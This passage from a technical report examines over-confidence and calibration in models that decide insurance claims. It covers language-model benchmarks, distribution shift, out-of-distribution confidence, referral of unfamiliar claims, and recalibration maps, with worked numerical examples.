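Better reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce over-confidence. Ravikumar cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason reduced their ability to abstain by 24% on average. That average covers only two pairs of models. Ravikumar also acknowledges that training for honesty has since narrowed the gap in deployed systems.

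### When the right answer is missing

Demir tested whether models notice when none of the answers is right. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick the holding (the legal ruling) that the court cited it for. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in some of the questions and added the option "none of these". A claims system has a comparable task when it must name the policy clause that justifies a denial and no clause does.

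In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for an answer and a confidence figure. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. Decision models, such as Jev, are built on language models but return a probability for each option. When the correct holding was missing, GPT-6 Luna still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. The ECE is better evidence of over-confidence than that average, which alone doesn't prove it because a calibrated model also gets some of its 91% answers wrong.

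GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was too high, but it still helped to separate better answers from worse ones. When Demir treated every answer below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the level that a decision model achieved by vetoing doubtful answers. Finding the right threshold requires questions with known answers, which for an insurer means audited claims.

The main study included 1,670 questions without a correct holding and didn't prompt models to state their confidence. Six ordinary language models picked a holding on 38% to 86% of these questions, and four decision models did so on 30% to 61%. Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding. Reporting a probability for each option therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions. Demir also cites other work in which decision models often overstate the probability of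 their most likely answer. The study covered one legal task with one prompt for each type of model, and it ran the language models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the exact rates may not apply to claims.

### From single steps to a whole decision

A model can be perfectly calibrated on each step of a claim and still be over-confident in its final decision. The best data on this come from *InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of 3,780 motor, property and health insurance claims built by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities. For each claim, six language models judged whether each of about 23 rules applied, then decided whether the insurer should pay. The researchers didn't ask the models for their confidence or calculate it, so the results measure accuracy and can't show directly whether the models were over-confident.

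| Model | Single rules right | All rules right, if errors were independent | All rules right, observed | Payout decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.48% | 35% | 36.90% | 80.05% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.58% | 28% | 31.96% | 79.29% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 14% | 26.43% | 76.64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 13% | 15.03% | 74.23% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.31% | 7% | 14.68% | 80.19% |
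| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 4% | 26.51% | 77.46% |

The third column is a rough calculation that raises each model's accuracy on single rules to the power of 23. It is close to the observed rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but for DeepSeek's model the observed rate is about six times higher. Some claims have fewer rules than others, and errors probably cluster in the harder files, which leaves more files free of errors. Multiplying step probabilities is therefore an unreliable way to calculate overall confidence.

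If GPT-5.6 Sol had stated a perfectly calibrated confidence for every rule, its confidence would have averaged about 95%, but only 80% of its payout decisions were right. An insurer that displayed the average rule confidence next to the recommendation would overstate the recommendation's reliability by about 15 points.

The payout decisions were right far more often than the full sets of rule judgements, because many rule errors don't change the outcome. Between 48% and 67% of claims, depending on the model, had a correct payout decision but at least one wrong rule judgement. Kimi K2.6 was the most accurate on payouts but the least accurate on full sets of rule judgements, so a person whose claim it correctly denied could receive a wrong reason. The researchers asked for the rule judgements and the payout decision in separate requests, so these results don't show what would happen if a model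 had to base its decision on its own rule judgements.

The claims are artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the six models tested, wrote the files from rules that experts and language models had extracted from policies, laws and real claim materials. This doesn't seem to have given it much advantage, since payout accuracy changed by at most 1.09 points for any model and type of insurance when DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote the files instead. Four claims experts who reviewed about a tenth of the claim families matched the reference payout decision 97% of the time. But the researchers acknowledge that real files are more ambiguous and may have missing or conflicting evidence, so accuracy in practice could be lower.

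The models repeated some errors across claims. DeepSeek's model misjudged one property insurance rule in 77% of the cases where it applied, and GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong 44% of the time about whether an expense fell under an exclusion. The researchers didn't test whether the models gave the same answer when asked again, but a model that consistently misreads a rule would probably repeat the mistake, and the high agreement between its answers would then make a wrong denial look safe.

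A denial can need fewer steps than a payment because one failed condition defeats a claim, but that condition may have several parts. In the benchmark's worked example, an exclusion blocks payment only if the excluded circumstance occurred, it has the required connection to the loss, the exclusion is legally valid and no exception applies. If a system's confidence in each part is a calibrated 95% and its errors are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Unless there is another ground for denial, a system that shows 95% confidence in the denial is over-confident by 14 points, nearly the same gap as in the insurer's top band.

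## Over-confidence on unfamiliar and changing claims

A model that was well calibrated on last year's claims can become badly calibrated even if its developer doesn't change it. Storms, new kinds of fraud and new policy terms change the claims that arrive or the rules for deciding them. The slides *individual claims reserving*, on estimating the future cost of claims, list extreme events, changes in the mix of claims and new regulation among the reasons insurers' data differ from year to year. Each of these distribution shifts affects the calibration curve differently.

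### Three kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, such as a hurricane can cause, the mix of claims changes, but the chance that any given kind of claim is not payable stays the same. In an invented example, a home insurer's model gives a score of 0.80 to two kinds of water claim: slow leaks, which are not payable 82% of the time, and storm damage, which is not payable 62% of the time. In a normal year, nine in ten claims with this score are slow leaks, so 80% of them are not payable, matching the score. After a hurricane, seven in ten are storm damage, so only 68% are not payable, and the calibration curve at 0.80 falls 12 percentage points below the diagonal. If the model had scored the two kinds separately, at 0.82 and 0.62, the hurricane would have changed the histogram under the curve but not the curve.

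*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) defines label shift as a change only in how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a fraud wave raises the share of non-payable claims from 5% to 15%, and the new fraudulent claims look just like the old ones. The true odds that a claim is not payable are then about 3.4 times the model's odds, so a claim scored at 0.30 has a 59% chance of not being payable. The whole curve rises above the diagonal, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1.21. The model under-predicts, so its recommendations to pay are over-confident. If the insurer refits the model during the wave, the model will over-predict once the wave ends, like model C, which harms honest claimants. Real fraud waves probably also bring new methods of fraud, which would bend the curve as well as raise it.

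Concept shift is a change in the relation between the facts in a file and the right decision. New policy wording or a court ruling can cause it. Suppose a model gives 400 claims a 0.95 probability of not being payable, and 380 of them are not payable. A court then strikes down an exclusion that was the only ground for denying 100 of those 380. Now only 280 of the 400, or 70%, are not payable. The top of the calibration curve falls by 25 points, while the rest may not move. A new exclusion instead raises the low end of the curve, where the model recommends payment with high confidence.

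Concept shift is common in tabular data, which consist of fields such as codes, dates and amounts. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) suggests that this is because datasets often lack variables that matter. If an insurer doesn't record roof age, and worn roofs become more common, the same recorded facts will justify denial more often even though the policy hasn't changed.

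*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested two models for tabular data: XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and TabPFN v2, a pretrained neural network. Both were less accurate on datasets with concept shift than on those with covariate shift. The comparison covered only nine datasets and measured accuracy, not calibration. Some of the gap may exist only because the concept-shift tasks were harder. Research on shift in tabular data is scarce, as *TableShift* also notes, so most of the evidence on calibration under shift comes from images.

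### Confidence far from the training data

An out-of-distribution claim belongs to a type that is absent or rare in the training data, such as claims for a treatment that didn't exist when the insurer fitted the model. Many classifiers are most confident on such cases, when their confidence should be low.

To see why, suppose an insurer fits a logistic regression with one input, the claim amount, to claims of up to $10,000. The model estimates the log-odds that a claim is not payable as −2 + 0.4 × the amount in thousands of dollars.

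| Amount claimed | Log-odds | Denial score |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| $20,000 | 6 | 0.998 |
| $30,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The boundary between paying and denying is at $5,000. Above it, the log-odds of denial rise linearly with the claim amount, regardless of whether the training data included claims of similar size. The model therefore gives a $30,000 claim about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being payable, even though the insurer has never seen a claim for that amount.

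Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network whose units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its score for every answer is a linear function of the inputs. A straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the scores for "pay" and "deny" change linearly with distance. Unless they change at the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%.

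Under the theorem, for almost any input *x* and any small number ε, there is a multiplier α such that the network's confidence at α*x* is at least 1 − ε. This requires that no region gives two answers identical weights, which Hein and colleagues expect to be true of almost any normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. In a claim file, a billed amount has no natural maximum, but a procedure code is either present or absent. If a developer caps every input, the theorem no longer applies, but the model may still be confident about unfamiliar claims.

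The theorem doesn't cover ensembles of decision trees, the usual models for claims data. A tree splits claims at thresholds learned from the training data, so it would treat a $30,000 claim like one just under $10,000. Its score would stop rising but wouldn't move back towards 0.5.

Adjusting the output doesn't remove the problem. If temperature scaling halved the log-odds of the $30,000 claim, the score would still be 0.993, so a rule that refers low-confidence claims would not refer this one. Hein and colleagues show that some other designs avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only to inputs close to a particular training example. When an input is far from all the examples, no unit responds, and the network gives every answer about the same probability.

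They also reduced the fault in ordinary image networks by changing the training. Half of each training batch was noise images, and the training penalized high confidence on those images or on the nearby variants that drew the most confidence. The networks became less confident on noise and on unrelated images, while their error rates on the original task stayed about the same. An insurer copying this method would have to decide what counts as a noise claim. It could shuffle fields between files, but some of the results would be ordinary claims.

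### How calibration holds up under shift

In an influential early comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google (2019) trained networks on images, text and online advertising records, then tested them on increasingly altered data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. The advertising data most resemble claim files, with 13 numerical and 26 categorical fields for each of 37 million records. In these records, they replaced category values at random to imitate codes that appear and disappear over time.

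The table gives the median ECE across the altered versions of each dataset.

| Data | Single network | Single network with temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Advertising clicks | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method tested as the data shifted further. Good calibration on familiar data usually didn't mean good calibration on shifted data.

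The ensembles did best on images. Each averages the probabilities of networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, and disagreement pulls the average away from the extremes. If five models scored an unfamiliar claim at 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.24, the ensemble's score would be 0.70. But if all five models had learned the same wrong rule, their average would be as confident as any one of them.

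On the advertising data, the ensemble's ECE was no better than a single network's. Its median Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385), and so was the calibration part of that score at most levels of shift. So the two measures of calibration give different results on the dataset that most resembles claims. An insurer has reason to test an ensemble but can't assume it will produce the large gains seen with images.

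Ovadia and colleagues also tested cases where none of the available answers was right. They trained classifiers to recognize DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct. Demir's language models were also over-confident on legal questions when the correct holding was missing from the choices.

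Those networks are now old, and random distortion only crudely imitates real change. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used natural shifts instead. The researchers trained 420 models across eight image tasks and tested them on data such as chest X-rays from a different hospital database, mammograms from other scanners, and tissue slides from hospitals with different staining methods. Some models started from random weights. Others were foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images, which the researchers fine-tuned for each task.

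The fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated under shift. Their size doesn't explain this, because a network of the same size trained from scratch did worse, and among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Ensembles of three models did better than single models on both familiar and shifted images, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models did best overall.

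Roschewitz and colleagues also compared training methods that discourage extreme probabilities. Label smoothing replaces a training label of 100% with a slightly lower figure, and entropy regularization rewards the model for spreading probability across the possible answers. Without recalibration, models trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, their ECE was half that of models trained in the standard way.

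However, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, and some kinds of recalibration had the same drawback. An insurer that made its model more cautious in case of a hurricane might therefore get under-confident scores in every ordinary month. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often large shifts occur and how much harm confident mistakes do.

None of the eight tasks involved tables or text, so these experiments don't test whether a language model that reads claim files would share the advantage. It might, because it is also a fine-tuned or general-purpose foundation model.

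### Slow drift

Shifts can also build up over years, and a well-documented case is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, summarize EuroSCORE's record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Patients who died | Average predicted risk | Predicted risk divided by observed rate |
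|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 4.1% | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| End of the period | 2.8% | 7.6% | 2.7 |

The model over-predicted death, but it was not over-confident. Survival was the more likely outcome for most patients, and the model's confidence in it was too low: by the end, it gave survival an average probability of 92.4%, when 97.2% of patients survived. A claims model with the same drift would come to resemble model C.

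The average prediction rose because patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. According to the original study, surgeons may also have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients as anaesthesia and care improved. Better care would explain why fewer patients died despite their greater risks. Both the mix of patients and the relation between their risk factors and the outcome had therefore changed.

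Discrimination gave no warning. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout and didn't steadily worsen.

The gap kept growing after 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers operations from 2002 to 2016, found that the average EuroSCORE for patients aged 70 to 79 rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while their mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* tested the model's successor, EuroSCORE II, on 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital. It concluded that EuroSCORE II underestimated mortality, since 2.4% of the patients died and the median prediction was 1.6%. This is weak evidence because the death rate should be compared with the average prediction, which a few patients at very high risk can raise well above the median.

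This drift can affect several kinds of model. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which Davis and colleagues used 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals to build several models of the risk of acute kidney injury, including a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. By 2012 all of them overestimated the risk, although their AUCs stayed around 0.75. The rate of injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%.

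Calibration can vary by place as well as over time, which matters to an insurer that buys a model from a vendor. When researchers tested a model of COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, it was as over-confident as model B, with a pooled calibration slope of 0.50. Observed deaths were 0.65 times the predicted number overall. In a new group of patients, that ratio could plausibly be from 0.23 to 1.89, so the same model might greatly over-predict deaths in one place and under-predict them in another.

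Using a model can itself cause drift. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of doctors who treat patients more actively when a model predicts high risk, which prevents some of the predicted deaths. Clinics might similarly change the codes or notes on claims that a model tends to deny. The same code would then carry different information about whether a claim is payable.

### Flagging unfamiliar claims for referral

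An operator can look for unfamiliar claims as they arrive and refer them to a human reviewer. The simplest method is a confidence threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes its use with the networks that Hein and colleagues trained on noise. The threshold can work with these networks because the training lowered their confidence on strange inputs. With an ordinary model, the $30,000 claim would easily pass the threshold.

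Other methods measure how far a claim is from the training data. One flags a claim if even the most similar training claims are far away, comparing either the original fields or a network's internal representation of them. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a related method that uses this distance to adjust a model's confidence. It improved calibration substantially on mammograms, worsened it on tissue slides with some recalibration methods, and had little effect on several other tasks. Another approach fits a separate model to estimate how common an input is, but Hein and colleagues cite work in which such models gave high typicality scores to inputs from outside the training data. An operator can also flag claims on which the models in an ensemble disagree.

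Ontario's workers' compensation board has used real claims to test a method for detecting unreliable predictions (Chechulin, Qu and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability of individual predictions estimation for claim risk scoring models*). The model predicts whether an injured worker will still be receiving loss-of-earnings benefits after three months. The researchers fitted it to part of the data, then added further claims labelled with the model's own predictions and fitted it again. They measured the unreliability of each prediction by how much the claim's score changed between the two versions. Predictions for the claims with the largest changes were poorly calibrated, and the model ranked those claims hardly better than chance. Predictions for the remaining claims were well calibrated.

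These results are encouraging because they come from actual claims, but the detector mostly flagged scores in the middle of the range, which already indicate doubt, so it could miss a confident mistake. Chechulin and colleagues also drew their test claims from the same data as their training claims, so they didn't test the method on data that had shifted. The outcome was how long benefits lasted, not whether a claim was payable.

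Any detector also sends some ordinary claims to reviewers. Suppose one flags 90% of unfamiliar claims and 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 claims are unfamiliar, it flags 585, of which 90 are unfamiliar. If a hurricane makes 6,000 of the 10,000 unfamiliar, it flags 5,600. Reviewers then have nearly ten times as many claims to check, when claimants most need quick decisions.

A new exclusion is a harder test. Suppose a home policy renewed on January 1 no longer covers water damage in a house that has been empty for more than 30 days. In February a policyholder claims $6,000 for a burst pipe. The file contains the usual cause code, photographs and plumber's invoice, and 95% of such claims were payable in the past. The model gives the claim a score of 0.05 and recommends payment at 95% confidence. But the house had been empty since November, so the claim isn't payable.

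All the methods would probably miss this claim. The model's confidence is high, the training data contain thousands of nearly identical claims, and a model of typical inputs would rate it as typical. The members of an ensemble would agree, because they were all trained on decisions made under the old wording. The Ontario method would add more burst-pipe claims that the model had labelled payable, so the score would hardly change. These detectors compare the facts in the file with past claims, and neither the file nor the past claims contain the new rule.

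Adding the policy edition to the file would help, since the new edition wouldn't appear in the model's training data. But a detector might then flag every claim under that edition, including thefts and fires that the exclusion doesn't affect. A fixed rule is more precise, and the insurer can write one because it wrote the exclusion and knows when it takes effect. It can ask every claimant with water damage whether the house was empty and refer the claims that the exclusion might cover.

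Unlike a missed exclusion, which costs the insurer money, a missed court ruling can cost the claimant money. If a court strikes down an exclusion, the model may keep recommending denial at 95% confidence for claims that are now payable, and the detectors would miss these claims for the same reason. To catch them, the insurer has to record the ground for each recommended denial and refer every claim where the court has rejected that ground.

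## What recalibration can and cannot correct

When an audit shows that a model's scores are wrong, the simplest repair is to correct the scores without changing the model. The operator uses audited claims that the model never trained on to fit a rule that turns each score into a new one, then applies that rule to every later score before anyone sees it. This doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so it also works for a model bought from a vendor.

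### Five maps

Most maps work on the log-odds of the score, *L* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

| Method | Log-odds of the corrected score | Values to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | *a* + *L* | *a* |
| Temperature scaling | *L* / *T* | *T* |
| Platt scaling | *a* + *bL* | *a* and *b* |
| Beta calibration | *a* + *b* ln(*s*) − *c* ln(1 − *s*) | *a*, *b* and *c* |
| Isotonic regression | Any curve that never falls | One value for each step |

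For the first four methods, the analyst chooses the parameter values that minimize log loss on the audited claims. Intercept correction moves every score in the same direction, which suits model C. Temperature scaling with *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which suits model B, whose correct temperature is 2. Platt scaling does both, and beta calibration can also pull high and low scores in by different proportions. Isotonic regression pools neighbouring claims, as it does when used to draw a calibration curve.

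The insurer's 2,000 audited claims show why the choice matters. Lowering the top band's score from 0.95 to 0.80 means multiplying its log-odds by 0.47, from 2.94 to 1.39. Raising the lowest band's score from 0.10 to 0.14 means multiplying its log-odds by 0.83. No single temperature can make both corrections, and the best compromise is a temperature of 1.5, which multiplies all the log-odds by 0.67.

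| Denial score | Observed share | Intercept | Temperature | Platt | Beta | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average (0.41 before) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
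| ECE (0.061 before) | | 0.070 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0 |

Intercept correction fixes the average but makes the ECE worse, because it also lowers scores that were already too low. Temperature scaling halves the gap for the highest scores but moves the average further from the truth, because most of these claims have low scores and it raises all of them. Platt scaling gets the average right and comes within about three points of the truth for the highest scores. Beta calibration fits almost perfectly, because this model's errors are larger at one end than at the other.

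Isotonic regression always has an ECE of zero on the claims used to fit it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes it as able to correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but more prone to overfitting. For example, if the 15 highest-scoring audited claims all happened to be non-payable, it would give every later claim in that range a score of 1.

### How much data a map needs

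An intercept correction mainly requires a good estimate of the overall rate, while Platt scaling also requires an estimate of the slope. With 2,000 claims, the 95% interval for the insurer's corrected top score runs from about 0.80 to 0.86. With 200 claims and the same pattern of errors, it would run from about 0.71 to 0.91, so the insurer couldn't tell whether these denials belong above or below a threshold of 0.90.

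More flexible maps need even more data. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compares three maps of increasing flexibility on 104 datasets with two possible outcomes. The maps performed similarly with few calibration cases, but the most flexible, quadratic scaling, outperformed the others as the number grew.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of maps, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranks each map by how often it achieved a lower Brier score than the alternatives, which include the uncorrected scores. With older kinds of tabular model, including random forests and boosted trees, the uncorrected scores won about half of their comparisons, and the best map won only about 60%. With newer tabular models, the three best maps, including beta calibration, won more than 70%. On images, the uncorrected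 scores won less than 20%. An insurer with boosted trees should therefore check whether its scores need correcting before adding a map.

Smooth maps did better than maps with steps. A version of isotonic regression that joins the steps with sloping lines beat the standard version. Methods based on bins scored well on ECE but tended to raise the Brier score, because they give the same score to claims that the model had ranked differently. This could be a particular problem for insurers, because insurance pricing data usually contain much noise and little signal, and *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) proves that isotonic regression produces only a few large groups from such data. The paper presents this as an advantage because a few groups are easy to explain, but a claimant may prefer a score that takes more of the file into account.

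How well Platt scaling works depends partly on which formula a program uses. Some programs apply the logistic curve to the score itself instead of its log-odds. In that version, no choice of *a* and *b* leaves every score unchanged, so it distorts the scores of a model that was already calibrated. Berta and colleagues found that it made the older tabular models worse, while the log-odds version was among the three best maps overall.

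*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for 21 kinds of classifier on tabular data. Beta calibration lowered log loss in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in 50%. Isotonic regression slightly raised log loss on average but lowered the Brier score by 3.7%. A few scores of exactly 0 or 1 would produce that pattern, since log loss penalizes a confident mistake far more heavily than the Brier score does. Some of the strongest models, including the boosted-tree program CatBoost, seldom benefited from any recalibration method. Part of the harm may come from the experiment's design, because holding back data for recalibration left less for training the model. An insurer with a separate audit sample wouldn't face that trade-off.

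### When a corrected score changes the decision

If a wrong denial costs nine times as much as a wrong payment, the threshold for denying a claim is a score of 0.90. When recalibration lowers the top band's score from 0.95 to 0.80, the system recommends paying the 400 claims in that band instead of denying them, and the cost of mistakes falls from 720 units to 320.

An imperfect recalibration map can be good enough. Temperature scaling leaves the top score at 0.88, which is eight points too high but still below the 0.90 threshold, so it stops the same 400 denials. Intercept correction leaves the score at 0.94 and stops none. The remaining error from temperature scaling matters if a wrong denial costs between 4 and about 7 times as much as a wrong payment, because the system would then keep denying claims that are cheaper to pay.

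The improvement comes from paying everyone in the band. With the map, the insurer pays the 80 people it would have wrongly denied, but it also pays the 320 claims it didn't owe. The other 320 units of cost remain because the map can't distinguish between the two groups.

### Claims with the same score

This limit applies to every map *g* that uses only the score. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the scores of two claims.

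- If *g* is strictly increasing, then *g*(*s*₁) is greater than *g*(*s*₂) exactly when *s*₁ is greater than *s*₂. The AUC depends only on these comparisons, so it can't change.
- If *s*₁ equals *s*₂, then *g*(*s*₁) equals *g*(*s*₂), whatever the shape of *g*, because a function gives only one output for each input.

Intercept correction, temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope are strictly increasing, so they don't change how claims are ranked. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't break existing ones. Berta and colleagues describe the same limit using refinement error, a measure of how poorly a model separates outcomes, which recalibration can increase but not reduce.

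Suppose a home insurer's model gives 300 claims a score of 0.95. Of these, 200 are ordinary claims, 90% of which are not payable, and 100 are storm claims, 60% of which are not payable. Overall, 240 of the 300 (80%) are not payable, so a perfect recalibration map lowers every score to 0.80. That is 10 points too low for an ordinary claim and 20 points too high for a storm claim.

| Treatment of the 300 claims | Brier score |
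|---|---|
| All scored at 0.95 | 0.1825 |
| All recalibrated to 0.80 | 0.1600 |
| Scored separately at 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.1400 |

Recalibration removes 0.0225 of the error but cannot remove the further 0.02 that a better model could. This limit also affects decisions. If a wrong denial costs six times as much as a wrong payment, denying all the claims costs 360 units and paying them all costs 240. Denying the ordinary claims and paying the storm claims would cost 180, but no threshold can separate the two groups when they share the same score.

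*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this remaining error, called grouping loss, which comes from variation in true probabilities among cases with the same score. An auditor can't measure it fully, because the true probability for a single claim is unknown, but can find a lower bound. The auditor divides claims with the same score by something in the file, such as the cause of loss, and compares the shares that weren't payable. In the storm example, this division reveals the whole 0.02. Small groups differ by chance, and wide score bins also create differences, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for both. They found grouping loss in image and language networks, notably when the data differed from the training data.

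*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) attributes grouping loss to information in the features that the model failed to use. If the claim file records the cause of loss, the insurer can use that information without changing the model, by fitting one recalibration map for storm claims and another for ordinary ones. Each map needs its own audited claims. This is practical for two or three large groups, but if the errors depend on combinations of a dozen fields, the insurer would in effect be building a new model.

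### When only the mix of claims changes

A hurricane can make both a model and a recalibration map outdated. If storm claims rise from a third to 70% of claims scored at 0.95, and the rate for each kind of claim stays the same, the true rate in that band falls from 80% to 69%, 11 points below the map's 0.80.

The insurer can correct this by reweighting the old claims, without deciding any new ones. Each audited storm claim counts 2.1 times (70% divided by 33.3%), and each ordinary claim counts 0.45 times (30% divided by 66.7%). The weighted share of non-payable claims is then 69%, and a map fitted to the weighted claims gives the right score. The insurer needs only the proportion of each kind of claim in the new period.

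Reweighting is reliable only if the old sample contains enough claims of the kind that has become common. Suppose only 3 of the 300 audited claims were storm claims. Each would count 70 times, and the weighted sample would be about as informative as six ordinary observations. If the sample had no storm claims, reweighting could not correct for them. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) cites this instability as a reason to look for other methods.

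Dong and colleagues also prove that a change in the mix of claims leaves the calibration curve unchanged exactly when the average true rate among claims with each score stays the same. If a hurricane doubled the number of storm claims, the old recalibration map would still work if storm claims were as likely to be payable as other claims with the same score. An insurer should therefore compare true rates within score bands before reacting to a change in intake.

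### When only the base rate changes

If non-payable claims become more common but still look like the old ones, the operator can use the same prior correction that undoes rebalancing. This intercept correction adds one number, calculated from the old and new base rates, to every claim's log-odds. For the earlier fraud wave, in which the rate rose from 5% to 15%, the number is 1.21.

Correcting for a new base rate works best on top of an existing recalibration map. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, simulated a fall in the base rate from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 labelled cases from before the change and 100 from after it. They measured the average squared gap between the corrected score and the true outcome rate among cases with the same original score. This gap was 0.019 for a map fitted to the old cases and 0.051 for one fitted to the new cases. The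 second map was fairly well calibrated, but 100 cases allowed so few bins that it lost most of the model's ability to separate outcomes. Fitting the map to the old cases and then correcting for the new base rate reduced the gap to 0.0034. Only the base rate changed in the simulation, which an insurer can't assume about its own claims.

*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) shows for credit risk that knowing the new base rate is not enough to determine the right correction. A bank may know roughly what share of its borrowers will default long before it knows which ones. An insurer is in a similar position if it has a reliable estimate of the share of non-payable claims but few audited files.

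Suppose half of an insurer's claims score 0.20 and half score 0.80, and the overall rate of non-payable claims is 40%. Dividing the odds by 1.87 gives scores of 0.12 and 0.68. Multiplying each score by 0.8 gives 0.16 and 0.64. Both sets of scores average 0.40, but with a denial threshold of 0.65, the insurer would deny half the claims under the first correction and pay them all under the second.

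The distribution of scores is a partial check on whether only the base rate has changed. If the original scores were calibrated at a base rate of 50%, and only the base rate had fallen to 40%, the share of claims scoring 0.80 would have dropped from 50% to 44%. If that share is still 50%, something else has changed, and the standard prior correction will produce scores that average about 0.435 instead of the target 0.40.

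In Tasche's example, the base rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the borrowers' scores also change. Of the eight methods he compares, seven reach the 5% target or come very close, while the standard prior correction gives 6%. The methods disagree about individual borrowers because they make different assumptions about how well the model still ranks them. The model's AUC was 0.80 before the change, but three methods, including the prior correction, produce probabilities that imply an AUC between 0.93 and 0.95. The other five keep it at about 0.80, a more cautious assumption that Tasche prefers. However, the bank can't check that assumption until it learns which borrowers default.

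### When the relation itself changes

Neither correction is justified when the same facts now lead to a different decision. Suppose the insurer has recalibrated its model perfectly on the 2,000 audited claims, and a court ruling like the one described earlier then makes 100 of the 400 claims in the top band payable. The number of claims in that band that are not payable falls from 320 to 220, and the overall share that are not payable falls from 39.3% to 34.3%.

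| Recalibrated score | True rate after the ruling | Score after prior correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

The prior correction adjusts the score of every claim. It leaves the top score 21 points too high and lowers the other four scores, which had been right, by two to five points. Reweighting would also fail, because the old audit recorded those 100 claims as not payable. Those labels are now wrong, and reweighting does not change labels.

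*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no method can solve this problem without new labels or further assumptions. In a version of the argument adapted to claims, a group of new claims all look the same and have the same score, and either 25% or 75% of them are not payable. The insurer sees the same data in both cases, so any procedure gives the same corrected score, which must be at least 25 points off in one of them.

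New labels would let the insurer fit a correct map, which would lower the top score to 0.55. But the 100 claims affected by the ruling are now all payable, while 73% of the other 300 are not, so 0.55 is too high for the affected claims and too low for the others. Recalibration would make the score correct on average, but the affected claimants would still have a score that favors denial.

### A test on language-model judges

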